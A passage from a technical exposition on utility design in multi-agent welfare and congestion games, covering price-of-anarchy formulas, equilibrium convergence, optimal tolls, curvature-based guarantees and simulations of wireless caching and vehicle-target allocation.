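Feige's theorem limits every utility design, including designs that give players more information than f does. If a design guaranteed more than 1 − 1/e at every equilibrium, and players could evaluate their utilities and reach an equilibrium in polynomial time, their adjustments would be an algorithm that the theorem rules out. Gairing's trees apply only to rules of the form f(j), but the argument does not assume P ≠ NP. That assumption is still unproven, although *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes new proofs of its algebraic analogue.

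### How long the players take to reach an equilibrium

The guarantee for Gairing's rule holds only once players are at or near an equilibrium. Each improving move raises the potential φ, but the credits for large crowds differ by tiny amounts, so the increase can be tiny. Gairing avoided this by setting f(j) to zero above a constant number of users, which slightly lowers the guarantee.

For example, suppose the credits are 1, 2/5, 1/5 and then zero, and all resource values are whole numbers with sum V. Every utility is then a multiple of 1/5, so every improving move raises φ by at least 1/5. Since φ never exceeds (1 + 2/5 + 1/5)·V = 1.6V, the players stop after at most 8V moves, in any order. In general, Gairing showed that the players can attain 1 − 1/e − ε in a number of moves proportional to V, with a factor that depends only on ε.

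This bound is polynomial if V is not too large compared with the numbers of players and resources. With arbitrary values, however, V can be exponential in the number of digits needed to write them. Gairing proved that finding a pure equilibrium is then PLS-complete under every non-constant rule, which means it is as hard as in general congestion games. Under a constant rule, each player can choose its best action once and never needs to change it, but the price of anarchy is n. Gairing also gave a centralised algorithm that attains the 1 − 1/e guarantee in polynomial time for arbitrary values, even when finding an exact equilibrium is hard.

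The difficulty also disappears when each player's actions are the bases of a matroid, meaning the largest sets that the matroid permits. Paccagnan and colleagues apply a theorem about congestion games with this structure. All bases of a matroid have the same size, called its rank. Examples include a sensor that watches exactly one of the areas within its range and a storage node that holds any five of the items available to it. A sensor that chooses between one large area and two small ones does not qualify, because its two actions contain different numbers of areas.

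With n players, m resources and a rank of at most q, the players reach an equilibrium after at most n²·m·q best responses. The reason is that the size of the credits does not matter, only their order:

1. A resource can pay at most n different credits, one for each possible number of users. List all the credits of all m resources in increasing order and number them from 1 to at most n·m, giving equal credits the same number.
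2. When a player switches to a best response, the matroid structure makes it possible to pair each resource it drops with one it adds, so that no pair lowers its credit and at least one pair raises it.
3. Replace each credit in the potential φ by its number on the list. The new potential rises by at least 1 with every such switch.
4. The n players together choose at most n·q resources, so the new potential is at most n·q times n·m.

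The bound does not depend on the resource values or on f, so it covers Gairing's rule without a cut-off. For the whole process to run in polynomial time, each player must also be able to compute a best response quickly. A node with room for five items can do so by sorting the items by the credit they would bring and taking the top five.

This structure speeds up the search but does not improve the guarantee for large systems. In Gairing's trees, every player chooses a single resource, so the action sets are matroid bases. The ratio still approaches e/(e − 1).

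### A simulation of wireless caching

Paccagnan and colleagues tested the optimal rule on a problem from mobile networks. Local stations can store popular items such as films and songs near the customers who request them, which reduces traffic at peak times. An item counts once no matter how many stations store it, so this is a covering problem. Earlier work on the same model had proposed the equal-share rule.

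The simulation used 10⁵ random instances, with 100 nodes and 1,000 items placed at random on an 800 × 800 grid. Customers request each item within a radius of 200 of its position, and only nodes inside that circle can store it. Each node has room for five items. The request rate of the r-th most popular item is 1/r^α, a pattern typical of real requests, with α between 0.6 and 0.9. In each instance, the players took turns making best responses until they reached an equilibrium.

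The optimal rule served more requests than equal shares at every value of α, both on average and in the worst instances. The average result does not follow from the theory, since the rule optimises only the worst case. For a large number of nodes, the theory guarantees 0.632 for the optimal rule and 0.5 for equal shares, and the worst simulated results were at least 10% better than these guarantees.

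Because the optimum was too hard to compute, the researchers divided the welfare at each equilibrium by the total request rate of all 1,000 items. No allocation can reach that total because the nodes have room for only 500 items, and for α = 0.7 the 500 most popular account for about 79% of requests. The true ratios of equilibrium welfare to the optimum are therefore higher than the measured ones. The comparison between the two rules is still fair because both have the same denominator.

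With α = 0.7, the nodes converged in 5.4 rounds on average under the optimal rule and 5.6 under equal shares, and never took more than 11. Every node makes one best response per round, so 11 rounds are 1,100 best responses, far below the matroid bound of 50 million for a system of this size.

The simulation did not include the identical-interest design or the marginal-contribution rule. The results therefore support the optimal rule over equal shares, but they don't show how much a caching network would gain by switching from the identical-interest design to the optimal rule. The identical-interest design has a worst-case guarantee of 0.5, the same as equal shares in large systems, but two rules with the same guarantee can perform differently in typical instances.

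## Diminishing returns: how far shared welfare is from the best rule

Most welfare functions with diminishing returns flatten less sharply than those of covering problems. Their shape determines how much welfare the identical-interest design can lose and how much a better rule can recover. Below, w has diminishing returns and never decreases.

### The exact price of anarchy of the identical-interest design

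For at most n players, Paccagnan and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy is exactly

1 + max { min(j, n−j) · [2w(j) − w(j−1) − w(j+1)] / w(j) },

where the maximum is over all j from 1 to n − 1. They state the formula for the marginal-contribution rule, which has the same equilibria as the identical-interest design.

The square bracket is the amount the j-th user adds minus the amount the next user would add. The loss therefore depends on how sharply returns fall at some level of use, relative to the welfare at that level. A ring game like those for covering problems shows why. Each player uses j consecutive resources worth 1 on a ring of at least 2j. It could switch to j other resources on the ring, where it would be user number j + 1, and also gain a private spare resource worth j times the bracket. If it switched alone, it would lose exactly that much on the ring, so it has no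 incentive to move. But if all the players switched together, every resource on the ring would again have j users, and the welfare would rise by the total value of the spares. With j = 1, this is the exchange game.

For sensors that each detect an event half the time, the expression in braces is 0.5 for j = 1, 0.33 for j = 2 and 0.21 for j = 3, and it keeps falling as j increases. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.5 whenever there are two or more sensors.

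The formula also gives both extremes:

- The price never exceeds 2. Because returns diminish, the j-th user adds at most the average, w(j)/j, and the next user adds at least zero. The bracket is therefore at most w(j)/j, and multiplying it by j gives at most w(j).
- The price is 1 only if the bracket is zero at every level, which means that w is linear. The players then have no effect on each other's contributions, so each can simply take its own best action. No redesign can improve on this.

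Even games where each player chooses a single resource can approach the worst case. Marden and Roughgarden give an example with w(j) = √j. Player 1 chooses between two resources worth 1, and player 2 chooses between the second of these and a third resource worth √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. If player 1 takes the second resource and player 2 the third, neither gains by moving, but the optimal welfare is 1.41 times as high. Adding a third player who can choose the third resource or a fourth one worth 0.414² raises the ratio to 1.52, and adding a fourth player in the same way raises it to 1.56. Longer chains approach 1.59, the ratio the formula gives for this welfare function.

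### What the best rule guarantees at a given curvature

A designer may know only roughly how fast returns diminish. In a distributed welfare game, the curvature is c = 1 − [w(n) − w(n−1)], the amount by which the last user's contribution falls short of the first user's. Vetta's refined bound of 1 + c for the identical-interest design follows from the exact formula. Each further user adds at least 1 − c, so j times the bracket in that formula is at most w(j) − j(1 − c). Since w(j) is at most j, dividing by w(j) gives at most c.

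Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable Mechanisms for Computing Near-Optimal Utility Functions*, found that if the designer may choose a rule for each welfare function, the best rules guarantee at least 1 − c/e of the optimal welfare at every equilibrium. No choice of rules guarantees more for all welfare functions with curvature up to c.

| Curvature c | Price of anarchy, identical interest | Price of anarchy, best rules | Guarantee, identical interest | Guarantee, best rules |
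|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 0.667 | 0.816 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.38 | 0.571 | 0.724 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.58 | 0.500 | 0.632 |

The proof builds every concave welfare function out of simple ones:

1. For each k from 1 to n, let Vₖ(j) = (1 − c)·j + c·min{j, k}. Each of the first k users adds 1, and each later user adds 1 − c. Any w with curvature at most c is a sum of these functions with nonnegative weights. For k between 1 and n − 1, the weight of Vₖ is [2w(k) − w(k−1) − w(k+1)]/c, and Vₙ gets whatever is needed for the weights to sum to 1. The drop in returns at level k, which determines the loss under the identical-interest design, thus also determines how much of Vₖ the function contains.
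2. The best rule for Vₖ has an explicit form. Its guarantee is 1 − c·kᵏe⁻ᵏ/k!, and its credits follow a recursion that starts from f(1) = 1. With c = 1 and k = 1, this is Gairing's recursion for covering problems. The lowest guarantee is the one for k = 1, which is 1 − c/e.
3. The designer adds up the rules for the functions Vₖ with the same weights. Each constraint of the design program is linear in w and f together once ρ is fixed, so if every part satisfies the constraints with the same ρ, their sum does too.

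A small example has three sensors, each with a 50% chance of detection. Here w is 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for one, two and three sensors, so c is 0.75, and w equals two thirds of V₁ plus one third of V₂. Combining the rules for V₁ and V₂ with these weights gives credits of 1, 0.70 and 0.55. The theorem guarantees a price of anarchy of at most 1.38, but checking all resource types for three players gives 1.30. Solving the design program gives slightly better credits of 1, 0.74 and 0.60, with a price of anarchy of 1.26, compared with 1.5 for the identical-interest design.

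Unlike the design program, this approach gives the designer a guarantee before w is known and needs no solver once it is known. A designer who does not know the curvature can set c = 1, which gives what Chandan and colleagues call the universal mechanism. Its guarantee is at least 1 − 1/e for every welfare function with diminishing returns. In vehicle-target problems, they found the mechanism to be close to the optimal rule at every success probability. They also extend the method to designers who know upper and lower limits on how w grows and bends. The building blocks then follow the upper limit up to some level k and grow like the lower limit after that.

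### Large gains from redesign when returns stop suddenly

The table above compares worst cases over whole classes of welfare functions. For a particular w, the gain from redesign can be larger. Suppose that each user of a resource adds one unit of welfare up to k users, and further users add nothing, so that w(j) = min{j, k}. If there are at least 2k players, the formula gives shared welfare a price of anarchy of 2 for every k, even when k is large, because all of the drop in returns occurs at a single level.

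Under the best rule, the guarantee is 1 − kᵏe⁻ᵏ/k!, which is 0.632 for k = 1, 0.729 for k = 2, 0.875 for k = 10 and 0.960 for k = 100. The price of anarchy therefore approaches 1 as k grows, while that of the identical-interest design stays at 2. Under diminishing returns, redesign can come arbitrarily close to halving the price of anarchy but cannot do better, because it is at most 2 under identical interest and never below 1.

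Central algorithms guided directly by the welfare have a similar weakness. *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (Fahrbach, Liaee and Zadimoghaddam, 2026) constructs problems with this welfare function in which the greedy algorithm stays at 1 − 1/e of the optimum, while the guarantee of the paper's algorithm approaches 1.

### A limit for every rule and every efficient algorithm

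Barman, Fawzi and Fermé (2020), in *Tight Approximation Guarantees for Concave Coverage Problems*, studied the same welfare functions without players. A central algorithm chooses a fixed number of sets from a collection, and a point that lies in j of the chosen sets contributes w(j) times its value. Their results depend on a number that they call the Poisson concavity ratio:

α = the smallest value of E[w(Nₓ)] / w(x) over x = 1, 2, 3, …

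Here Nₓ is a random number of users that follows a Poisson distribution with mean x, so it equals j with probability e⁻ˣxʲ/j!. The ratio is the average welfare of a resource with Nₓ users divided by the welfare of one with exactly x users. In a covering problem, the ratio is smallest at x = 1, where a resource has no users with probability 1/e, so α = 1 − 1/e.

Their algorithm first solves a linear program that may choose fractions of sets, and then rounds the fractions to whole sets. Rounding makes the number of times a point is covered uncertain, but the researchers proved that it preserves at least a fraction α of the value. They also proved that guaranteeing more than α is NP-hard if w grows more slowly than linearly. Their proof generalises Feige's construction so that each division of the points covers every point x times, while parts from different divisions overlap like random ones.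 The algorithm also works under a matroid constraint, which covers players with different action sets. The ratio α is never below 1 − c/e.

No utility rule can beat α either when the number of players is unlimited, and this does not depend on any assumption about P and NP. For resources with j users in the equilibrium and x different users in the optimum, the design program requires

ρ · w(j) ≥ w(x) + j·f(j) − x·f(j+1).

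We multiply this inequality by the Poisson probability of j, with mean x, and sum over all j from 0. Since j times the probability of j equals x times the probability of j − 1, the credits cancel, leaving ρ · E[w(Nₓ)] ≥ w(x). The price of anarchy is therefore at least 1/α.

The next table compares this limit with the exact formula for the identical-interest design. The value of α for logarithmic welfare comes from Fahrbach and colleagues, and the others come from Barman and colleagues or follow from their formulas.

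| Welfare function, many players | Price of anarchy, identical interest | Lower limit for any rule, 1/α |
|---|---|---|
| Covering | 2 | 1.58 |
| Up to 2 users count | 2 | 1.37 |
| Up to 10 users count | 2 | 1.14 |
| Square root, √j | 1.59 | 1.29 |
| Harmonic, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j | 1.50 | 1.26 |
| Logarithmic, proportional to log(1 + j) | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Detection, p = 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Detection, p = 0.1, up to 5 users count | 1.80 | 1.18 |

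The harmonic function comes from proportional approval voting, a method of electing committees, where it measures a voter's satisfaction when j candidates they approved are elected. The last two rows describe the same sensors, except that in the final row a sixth sensor adds nothing. This cap hardly changes the price of anarchy under a good rule, but raises it from 1.10 to 1.80 under the identical-interest design. A designer who approximates a smooth welfare function by one with a cut-off can therefore make the players' bad equilibria much worse.

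A simpler rule sometimes comes close to the limit. For the equal-share rule, Paccagnan and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy is the largest value of

w(l)/w(j) + min(j, n−l)/j − min(l, n−j) · w(j+1)/[(j+1)·w(j)]

over all levels of use 1 ≤ l ≤ j ≤ n, where the last term is zero if j = n. For square-root welfare this gives 1.30 with many players, so the best rule can improve on equal shares by less than 1%. More generally, they found that equal shares are close to optimal for w(j) = jᵈ when d is between 0.5 and 1, and that the gap widens as d falls towards 0, the covering case.

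### Vehicles and targets

In the vehicle-target problem with success probability p, the j-th vehicle adds (1 − p)^(j−1) after scaling, so the bracket in the formula for identical interest is p(1 − p)^(j−1). The maximum is at j = 1, where the bracket is p and w(1) is 1, so the identical-interest design has a price of anarchy of 1 + p with two or more vehicles. The loss is small when vehicles are unreliable, because several of them can usefully attack the same target.

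With ten vehicles and p = 0.8, Paccagnan and colleagues report guarantees of 0.556 for the marginal-contribution rule, 0.568 for equal shares and 0.688 for the optimal rule. The first two are nearly equal, but the marginal-contribution rule fails in exchange games, while equal shares fails when vehicles crowd together. Under equal shares, all ten may attack one target worth 1, although two would achieve almost as much, because each of the other eight has only a separate target worth 0.125 as an alternative. On the scale with w(1) = 1, welfare is then 1.25. If those eight moved to their own targets, it would be 1.2 + 8 × 0.125 = 2.2, which is 1.76 times as much.

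Crowding gets worse with more vehicles, while the price of anarchy for the identical-interest design stays the same. Equal shares therefore do not always give a better guarantee than marginal contributions, which settles the question that Marden and Roughgarden left open. With p = 0.5 and ten vehicles, the price of anarchy is 1.58 for equal shares and 1.5 for marginal contributions. The value for equal shares approaches 2 as the number of vehicles grows.

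The optimal rule does better than both, but its guarantee cannot always reach the limit set by α, which is (1 − e⁻ᵖ)/p for this problem. At p = 0.8 and with ten vehicles, the guarantee and the limit agree to three decimals. At p = 0.5, the design program gives a guarantee of about 0.777 for a large number of vehicles, while the algorithm of Barman and colleagues attains 0.787. Barman and colleagues point out that their algorithm can outperform the price of anarchy in this problem, but not when w(j) = min{j, k}. Local credits therefore give a weaker guarantee than the best central algorithm, although the difference here is about one percentage point.

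### Simulated vehicles

Paccagnan and colleagues also generated 10⁵ random instances with ten vehicles, eleven targets and p = 0.8. Each vehicle could choose between two randomly drawn targets, and target values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The instances were small enough to search exhaustively, so the researchers could compare each instance's worst equilibrium with its true optimum.

| Rule | Guarantee in theory | Price of anarchy in theory | Lowest share of the optimum in the simulation | Same result as a ratio |
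|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution (same equilibria as identical interest) | 0.556 | 1.80 | 0.715 | 1.40 |
| Equal share | 0.568 | 1.76 | 0.744 | 1.34 |
| Optimal | 0.688 | 1.45 | 0.802 | 1.25 |

The three rules ranked in the same order as in theory, and the optimal rule's advantage extended beyond the single worst instance. For every threshold up to 95% of the optimum, fewer instances had a worst equilibrium at or below the threshold under the optimal rule than under either of the other two.

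The simulated worst cases are milder than the theoretical ones, which the researchers attribute in part to the restricted action sets. But the restriction cannot explain the gap for equal shares, because the crowding game above satisfies it, with one shared target and one alternative for each vehicle. Chains like the one for square-root welfare also satisfy it, and with p = 0.8 three vehicles are enough for a ratio of 1.77 under marginal contributions. The simulation could have generated both kinds of bad instance, but random draws rarely produce the target values and options they require.

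A second simulation is less favourable to redesign. Chandan and colleagues used the same kind of instance, with 1,000 random draws and p equal to 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, to compare the universal mechanism with equal shares and with the identical-interest design. They let the vehicles take turns making best responses and recorded where they stopped, rather than searching for the worst equilibrium. At every p, the worst run under the universal mechanism was better than the worst run under either other design, and the identical-interest design had the poorest worst run. But the identical-interest design also had the highest median and 25th percentile. Under all three designs, at least a quarter of the runs ended at an optimal allocation.

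The two simulations are consistent because one measures the worst equilibrium in an instance, while the other measures the equilibrium the vehicles happen to reach. A designer who can accept an occasional poor result may therefore have reason to prefer shared welfare in such a system, even though its guarantee is lower. Chandan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and suggest future work on designing utilities for the expected result.

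### Random welfare functions

The vehicle-target results concern one family of welfare functions, but Chandan and colleagues, in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, tested 10⁵ random functions with diminishing returns. To generate each function, they drew ten numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, sorted them from largest to smallest, and used them in that order as the welfare added by each successive user. For each function, they then solved one linear program for the exact price of anarchy of the identical-interest design and another for that of the optimal rule.

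On average, the optimal rule lowered the price of anarchy by a factor of about 1.144, so its guarantee was about 14% higher. For example, a guarantee of 0.70 would become 0.80. The factor is never below 1, because the marginal-contribution rule is one of the rules that the design program optimizes over.

The average gain of 1.144 depends on how the researchers drew the functions. Sorted uniform numbers tend to fall in fairly even steps. If the steps were exactly even, with successive users adding 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, the price of the identical-interest design would be only 1.125, and no rule could improve on it by a larger factor. The average gain must therefore come partly from functions with an unusually large gap between two neighbouring draws. Functions that rise steadily and then stop, for which redesign helps most, are very rare in such a sample. A designer who knows w can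 compute both prices directly instead of relying on the average.

Each of the experiment's 10⁵ comparisons sets the worst game for one design against the worst game for the other, usually a different game, and none of the games are drawn at random. The average therefore shows that better guarantees are available for most welfare functions of this kind, and roughly how much better. It does not show that players in a typical system would produce 14% more welfare. In some games, such as the crowding game, players produce less under the optimal rule.

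## Increasing returns and congestion costs: where shared welfare does worst

Under diminishing returns, the price of anarchy of the identical-interest design is at most twice that of the best rule. Under increasing returns, this ratio can be almost as large as the number of players, and in some games with costs it is infinite. Paccagnan and Marden mention clustering, image segmentation and power allocation in communication networks as problems with increasing returns.

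### The exact price of anarchy with increasing returns

For increasing returns and every rule with f(1) = 1 and f(j) ≥ 1 for all j, Paccagnan and Marden proved that the price of anarchy with at most n players is exactly

(w(n)/n) · max { j·f(j)/w(j) },

where the maximum is over all j from 1 to n. The marginal-contribution rule and the equal-share rule both meet the conditions, because every user adds at least 1.

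The upper bound has a short proof. Let a be an equilibrium, o an optimal allocation and K the maximum in the formula.

1. If player i switches alone to its optimal action, it receives a credit of at least 1 per unit of value, so its utility is at least the total value of the resources in oᵢ. Summed over all players, this is at least Σᵣ vᵣ · |o|ᵣ.
2. With increasing returns, welfare per user is highest when all n players share a resource, so l ≥ (n/w(n)) · w(l) for every number of users l. The sum in step 1 is therefore at least (n/w(n)) · W(o).
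3. No player gains by switching, so the players' total utility at a is at least as large. It is also at most K · W(a), because j·f(j) ≤ K · w(j).

Together these steps give W(o) ≤ (w(n)/n) · K · W(a).

A game with two resources attains the formula's value for j = n. All n players use resource A, which is worth 1, and each receives f(n). Resource B is empty and worth f(n). A player who moves there alone still receives f(n), so nobody gains by moving. If all the players moved, welfare would rise from w(n) to f(n) · w(n), so the ratio is f(n). For smaller j, A becomes a ring of n resources with j users each, and B is worth j·f(j).

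At j = 1, the expression in braces equals 1, so the price of anarchy is at least w(n)/n. The equal-share rule attains this value, as does every other rule with credits between 1 and w(j)/j. Credits below 1 do not help either. Suppose each of n players has a private resource worth 1 and can also use a common resource worth 1. Welfare is n if all players stay on their private resources and w(n) if they all use the common one. A player who moves alone is the only user of its resource before and after the move, so it receives f(1) both times, whatever else the designer chooses.

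The simplest optimal rule is f(j) = 1 for every j. Each player then picks the action with the highest total value, without needing to observe the other players or revise its choice. Marden and Jensen (2018), in *Optimal Utility Design in Convex Distributed Welfare Games*, proved that only the equal-share rule combines the lowest price of anarchy with the best price of stability possible at that price of anarchy.

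### Two examples and the reason for the gap

The figures in this table follow from the theorem:

| Welfare function | Players | Price of anarchy, best rule | Price of anarchy, identical interest | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w(j) = j^1.5 | 20 | 4.47 | 6.62 | 1.48 |
| w(j) = j² | 20 | 20 | 39 | 1.95 |
| w(j) = j³ | 20 | 400 | 1,141 | 2.85 |
| w(j) = j up to 9 players, w(10) = 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 991 | 9.91 |

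With quadratic welfare and twenty players, the best possible price of anarchy is 400/20 = 20. The identical-interest design has a price of anarchy of 400 − 361 = 39, which is the welfare the twentieth player adds by joining a resource, or f(20) under the marginal-contribution rule. For w(j) = jᵈ in general, the ratio of the identical-interest design's price of anarchy to the best possible one approaches d as the number of players grows.

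The gap is much larger when nearly all the welfare depends on the last player. Let w(j) = j for j < n and w(n) = M, where M is large. The theorem gives M/n for the best rule and M − n + 1 for the identical-interest design. As M grows, the ratio of the second value to the first approaches n. This ratio cannot exceed n, because a player's marginal contribution to a resource is never more than the resource's total welfare.

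In the table's last row, ten players on a resource worth 1 produce a welfare of 1,000. If any one of them left, the other nine would produce only 9, so the marginal-contribution rule gives each player a utility of 991. These utilities add up to 9,910, although the welfare is only 1,000. A player will leave for an empty resource only if it is worth more than 991, even though all ten players together would produce a thousand times its value there. The identical-interest design has the same equilibria, so the same threshold applies.

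Under equal shares, each of the ten players receives 100 and will move to any resource that gives more. Suppose the empty resource is worth 101. When the first player moves there, welfare falls from 1,000 to 110. As in the covering town, the players have to pass through a worse allocation to reach the better one. The other nine now receive 1 each where they are and would receive 101 at the new resource, so they follow one by one, and welfare ends at 101,000.

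Even the best rule gives a weak guarantee under increasing returns. With quadratic welfare and twenty players, it guarantees 5% of the optimum, compared with 2.6% for the identical-interest design. Paccagnan and Marden call this performance "rather poor". The two robots that can lift a crate only together are the extreme case. As the welfare that one player can produce alone approaches zero, w(n)/n grows without limit when welfare is rescaled so that w(1) = 1. Under any choice of f, a player facing an empty resource cannot tell from its own credit whether others would follow.

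### Congestion costs and marginal-cost tolls

Congestion games with costs are the best-studied case in which each additional user adds more to the total cost than the one before. If k drivers use a road, each takes time ℓ(k), so the road adds k·ℓ(k) to the total cost. The price of anarchy is here the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The games are called atomic when each driver's choice noticeably affects the others.

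A designer who can program the drivers can give each one any cost function. Otherwise, the designer can charge tolls, which change what the drivers minimise but do not count towards the total cost. Chandan and colleagues treat both as the same design problem.

The marginal-cost toll, an idea that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, charges each driver for the delay it causes to the others:

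τ(k) = (k − 1) · [ℓ(k) − ℓ(k−1)].

Adding the driver's own delay gives k·ℓ(k) − (k−1)·ℓ(k−1), the amount by which the driver raises the total cost. This is the marginal-contribution rule for costs, so the equilibria are the same as when every driver minimizes the total cost.

In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) proved that giving every driver the system welfare as their utility has a price of anarchy of exactly 3 when delays are affine. Drivers who care only about their own delay do better, with a price of anarchy of 2.5.

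Two drivers are enough to reach a ratio of 3. Suppose every road takes k minutes when k drivers use it. Driver 1 can take road A, or a detour over road B and two side roads that nobody else uses. Driver 2 can take road B, or a detour over road A and two other side roads that nobody else uses.

| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Time of driver 1 | Time of driver 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detour | detour | 3 | 3 | 6 |
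| road A | detour | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| detour | road B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| road A | road B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When both drivers take their detours, either could save a minute by switching to their direct road, but this would add a minute to the other's trip. The total would not change, so a driver who minimises it has no reason to switch, and it stays at 6 when it could be 2. A selfish driver switches, which gives the other driver a reason to switch too. The shared objective can also keep drivers on their detours without an exact tie. If each driver's side roads together take 1.9 minutes instead of 2, the total rises from 5.8 to 5.9 when one driver switches alone, and the ratio only falls from 3 to 2.9.

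The differences grow when delays rise more steeply. The next table gives the prices of anarchy that Paccagnan and colleagues report for polynomial delays of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients. They computed the optimal local tolls by linear programming.

| Degree d | No tolls | Total cost as every driver's objective | Optimal local tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.012 |
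| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.101 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.551 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 55.452 |
| 5 | 1,513.57 | 2,124.21 | 220.401 |
| 6 | 12,345.20 | 21,337.00 | 967.533 |

For polynomial delays of every degree, sharing the total cost gives a worse guarantee than leaving the drivers selfish. Its price of anarchy is 1.5 times that of the optimal local tolls for affine delays and 22 times at degree 6.

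When congestion is milder than in the affine case, the designs' prices of anarchy are closer together. Chandan and colleagues compared them for twenty players, where a resource with j users has total cost jᵈ and d is between 1 and 2. At d = 2, where delay is proportional to the number of users, the price of anarchy is 1.49 times the optimal one under marginal contributions and 1.24 times under equal shares, where each player bears its own delay. These factors fall to 1.33 and 1.09 at d = 1.5, and to 1.15 and 1.03 at d = 1.2.

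### Why the same tolls are optimal for tiny drivers

Traffic models often treat drivers as a continuous flow in which each driver has a negligible effect on congestion. In these nonatomic games, marginal-cost tolls make every equilibrium optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1. This is because the total cost is a convex function of the flows under standard assumptions, so every local minimum is also a global one.

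The two-driver example shows where the atomic case departs from this. Suppose each driver becomes a stream of traffic of size 1. A road with flow x has a total cost of x², which changes at the rate 2x. If both streams take their detours, every road in use has a flow of 1. Moving a small amount of traffic from driver 1's detour to road A lowers total cost at a rate of 2 on each of three roads and raises it at a rate of 2 on one, so the traffic moves and the poor equilibrium disappears.

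If a whole driver moved from the detour to road A, the cost of each of the detour's three roads would fall by only 1, while road A's cost would rise from 1 to 4. The total saving and the increase are both 3, so the driver stays. A large step raises the new road's cost by more, and lowers the old roads' costs by less, than the rates at the current flows imply.

A system with many drivers can still do badly. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) explains that the equilibria approach those of the continuous model only if each driver's effect on congestion vanishes as the number of drivers grows. This happens when a fixed road network carries more and more drivers, each a smaller share of the traffic, but not when the network grows with the number of drivers. A region made up of half a million separate copies of the two-driver example has a million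 drivers and still has a ratio of 3.

Even when the equilibria converge, the known bounds on the remaining distance depend on the details of the game, and the number of drivers needed to make that distance small may be very large. The continuous model also fits some systems badly at any size. Paccagnan and Gairing mention scheduling and sensor allocation, and point out that a few vehicles can change the congestion on a small city street.

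### What the best local tolls do

A local toll depends only on the road's delay function and the number of drivers on the road, so it stays valid when drivers change their destinations or the operator adds a road. It corresponds to the utility rule f in a welfare game. When the delay is k, the recursion that Paccagnan and colleagues derive gives the following perceived costs for many drivers, scaled so that a sole user faces a cost of 1.

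| Drivers on the road | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost as objective | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Own delay only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Optimal local rule | 1 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 2.58 |

The optimal rule makes drivers less sensitive to congestion than selfish drivers are, while sharing the total cost makes them more sensitive. In the two-driver example, the optimal rule gives each driver a cost of 3 for taking the detour and 1.50 for joining the other driver on a direct road, so the driver switches. Both drivers could stay on their detours only if the side roads were much shorter.

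A rule can also go too far in this direction. If two drivers share a road and one could switch to an empty road that takes 1.5 minutes, the optimal rule gives that driver no reason to switch, so the total stays at 4 when it could be 2.5. Sharing the total cost would prevent this, because the driver would face a cost of 3 on the crowded road. The designer has to balance the two kinds of failure, as in the exchange and crowding games for covering problems.

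To collect these costs as tolls, the operator multiplies them by 2.012, which leaves the equilibria unchanged and keeps the tolls positive. The tolls for one to four drivers are about 1.01, 1.02, 1.06 and 1.19, compared with marginal-cost tolls of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The optimal toll is almost a flat charge for each road used, so a driver whose detour uses three roads pays it three times.

When the degree is low, a flat toll, which does not vary with congestion, works nearly as well as the optimal local toll. Paccagnan and colleagues found that the best flat local tolls give a price of anarchy of 2.15 for affine delays and 5.33 for quadratic ones. In the quadratic case, the operator charges three times the coefficient of k² and nothing for the other terms of the delay. At degree 6 the flat toll is much worse, with a price of anarchy of 3,326 against 968 for the optimal local toll, but it still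 improves on the 12,345 without tolls.

### Altruistic players

Research on altruism reached the same results by asking what happens when people care about one another. In the usual model, player i minimises a mixture of its own cost and the total cost:

(1 − αᵢ) · (own cost) + αᵢ · (total cost).

A player with αᵢ = 0 is selfish and one with αᵢ = 1 is fully altruistic, so the identical-interest design sets αᵢ = 1 for every player. *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) bounds the price of anarchy for linear congestion games in which all players are equally altruistic. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* extends this work to other classes of games and to players who differ in their altruism. Its journal version, *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues), also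 covers nonatomic games.

| Class of games | Selfish players | Equal altruism α | Full altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion games | 2.5 | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 3 |
| Fair cost sharing | n | n/(1 − α) | unbounded |
| Valid utility games with monotone welfare | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion games, one resource each from the same list | 4/3 | 4/(3 + α) | 1 |

The two-driver example shows why altruism hurts in the first row. Drivers who care more about delaying each other put up with longer detours. Under the mixed objective, both drivers stay on their detours whenever s ≤ 1 + α, where s is the time that each driver's side roads take. The worst ratio in this family of games is therefore 2 + α, which rises from 2 to 3 as α goes from 0 to 1.

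Altruism does the most damage in fair cost-sharing games (the second row), where the users of each facility split its fixed cost equally. Suppose n ≥ 2 players share a facility that costs K, and an unused facility costs 1. If one player switches, the others still have to pay K, so the total cost rises to K + 1. Fully altruistic players therefore stay, however large K is. A selfish player pays K/n by staying and 1 by switching, and therefore switches if K exceeds n.

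No utility rule f can bring the price of anarchy below n in these games. As in the example for increasing returns, each player may have a private facility that costs 1 when a common facility with the same cost would serve everybody. Equal shares are therefore optimal, while the identical-interest design has no finite bound on its price of anarchy.

Full altruism helps in the last row because every player chooses exactly one resource from the same set. If an allocation is not optimal, some resource has more users than in the optimum and another has fewer. When the total cost k·ℓ(k) of each resource is convex, moving one player from a resource with too many users to one with too few cannot raise the total cost, and at least one such move lowers it. A fully altruistic player would make a move that lowers the total cost, so every pure equilibrium is optimal.

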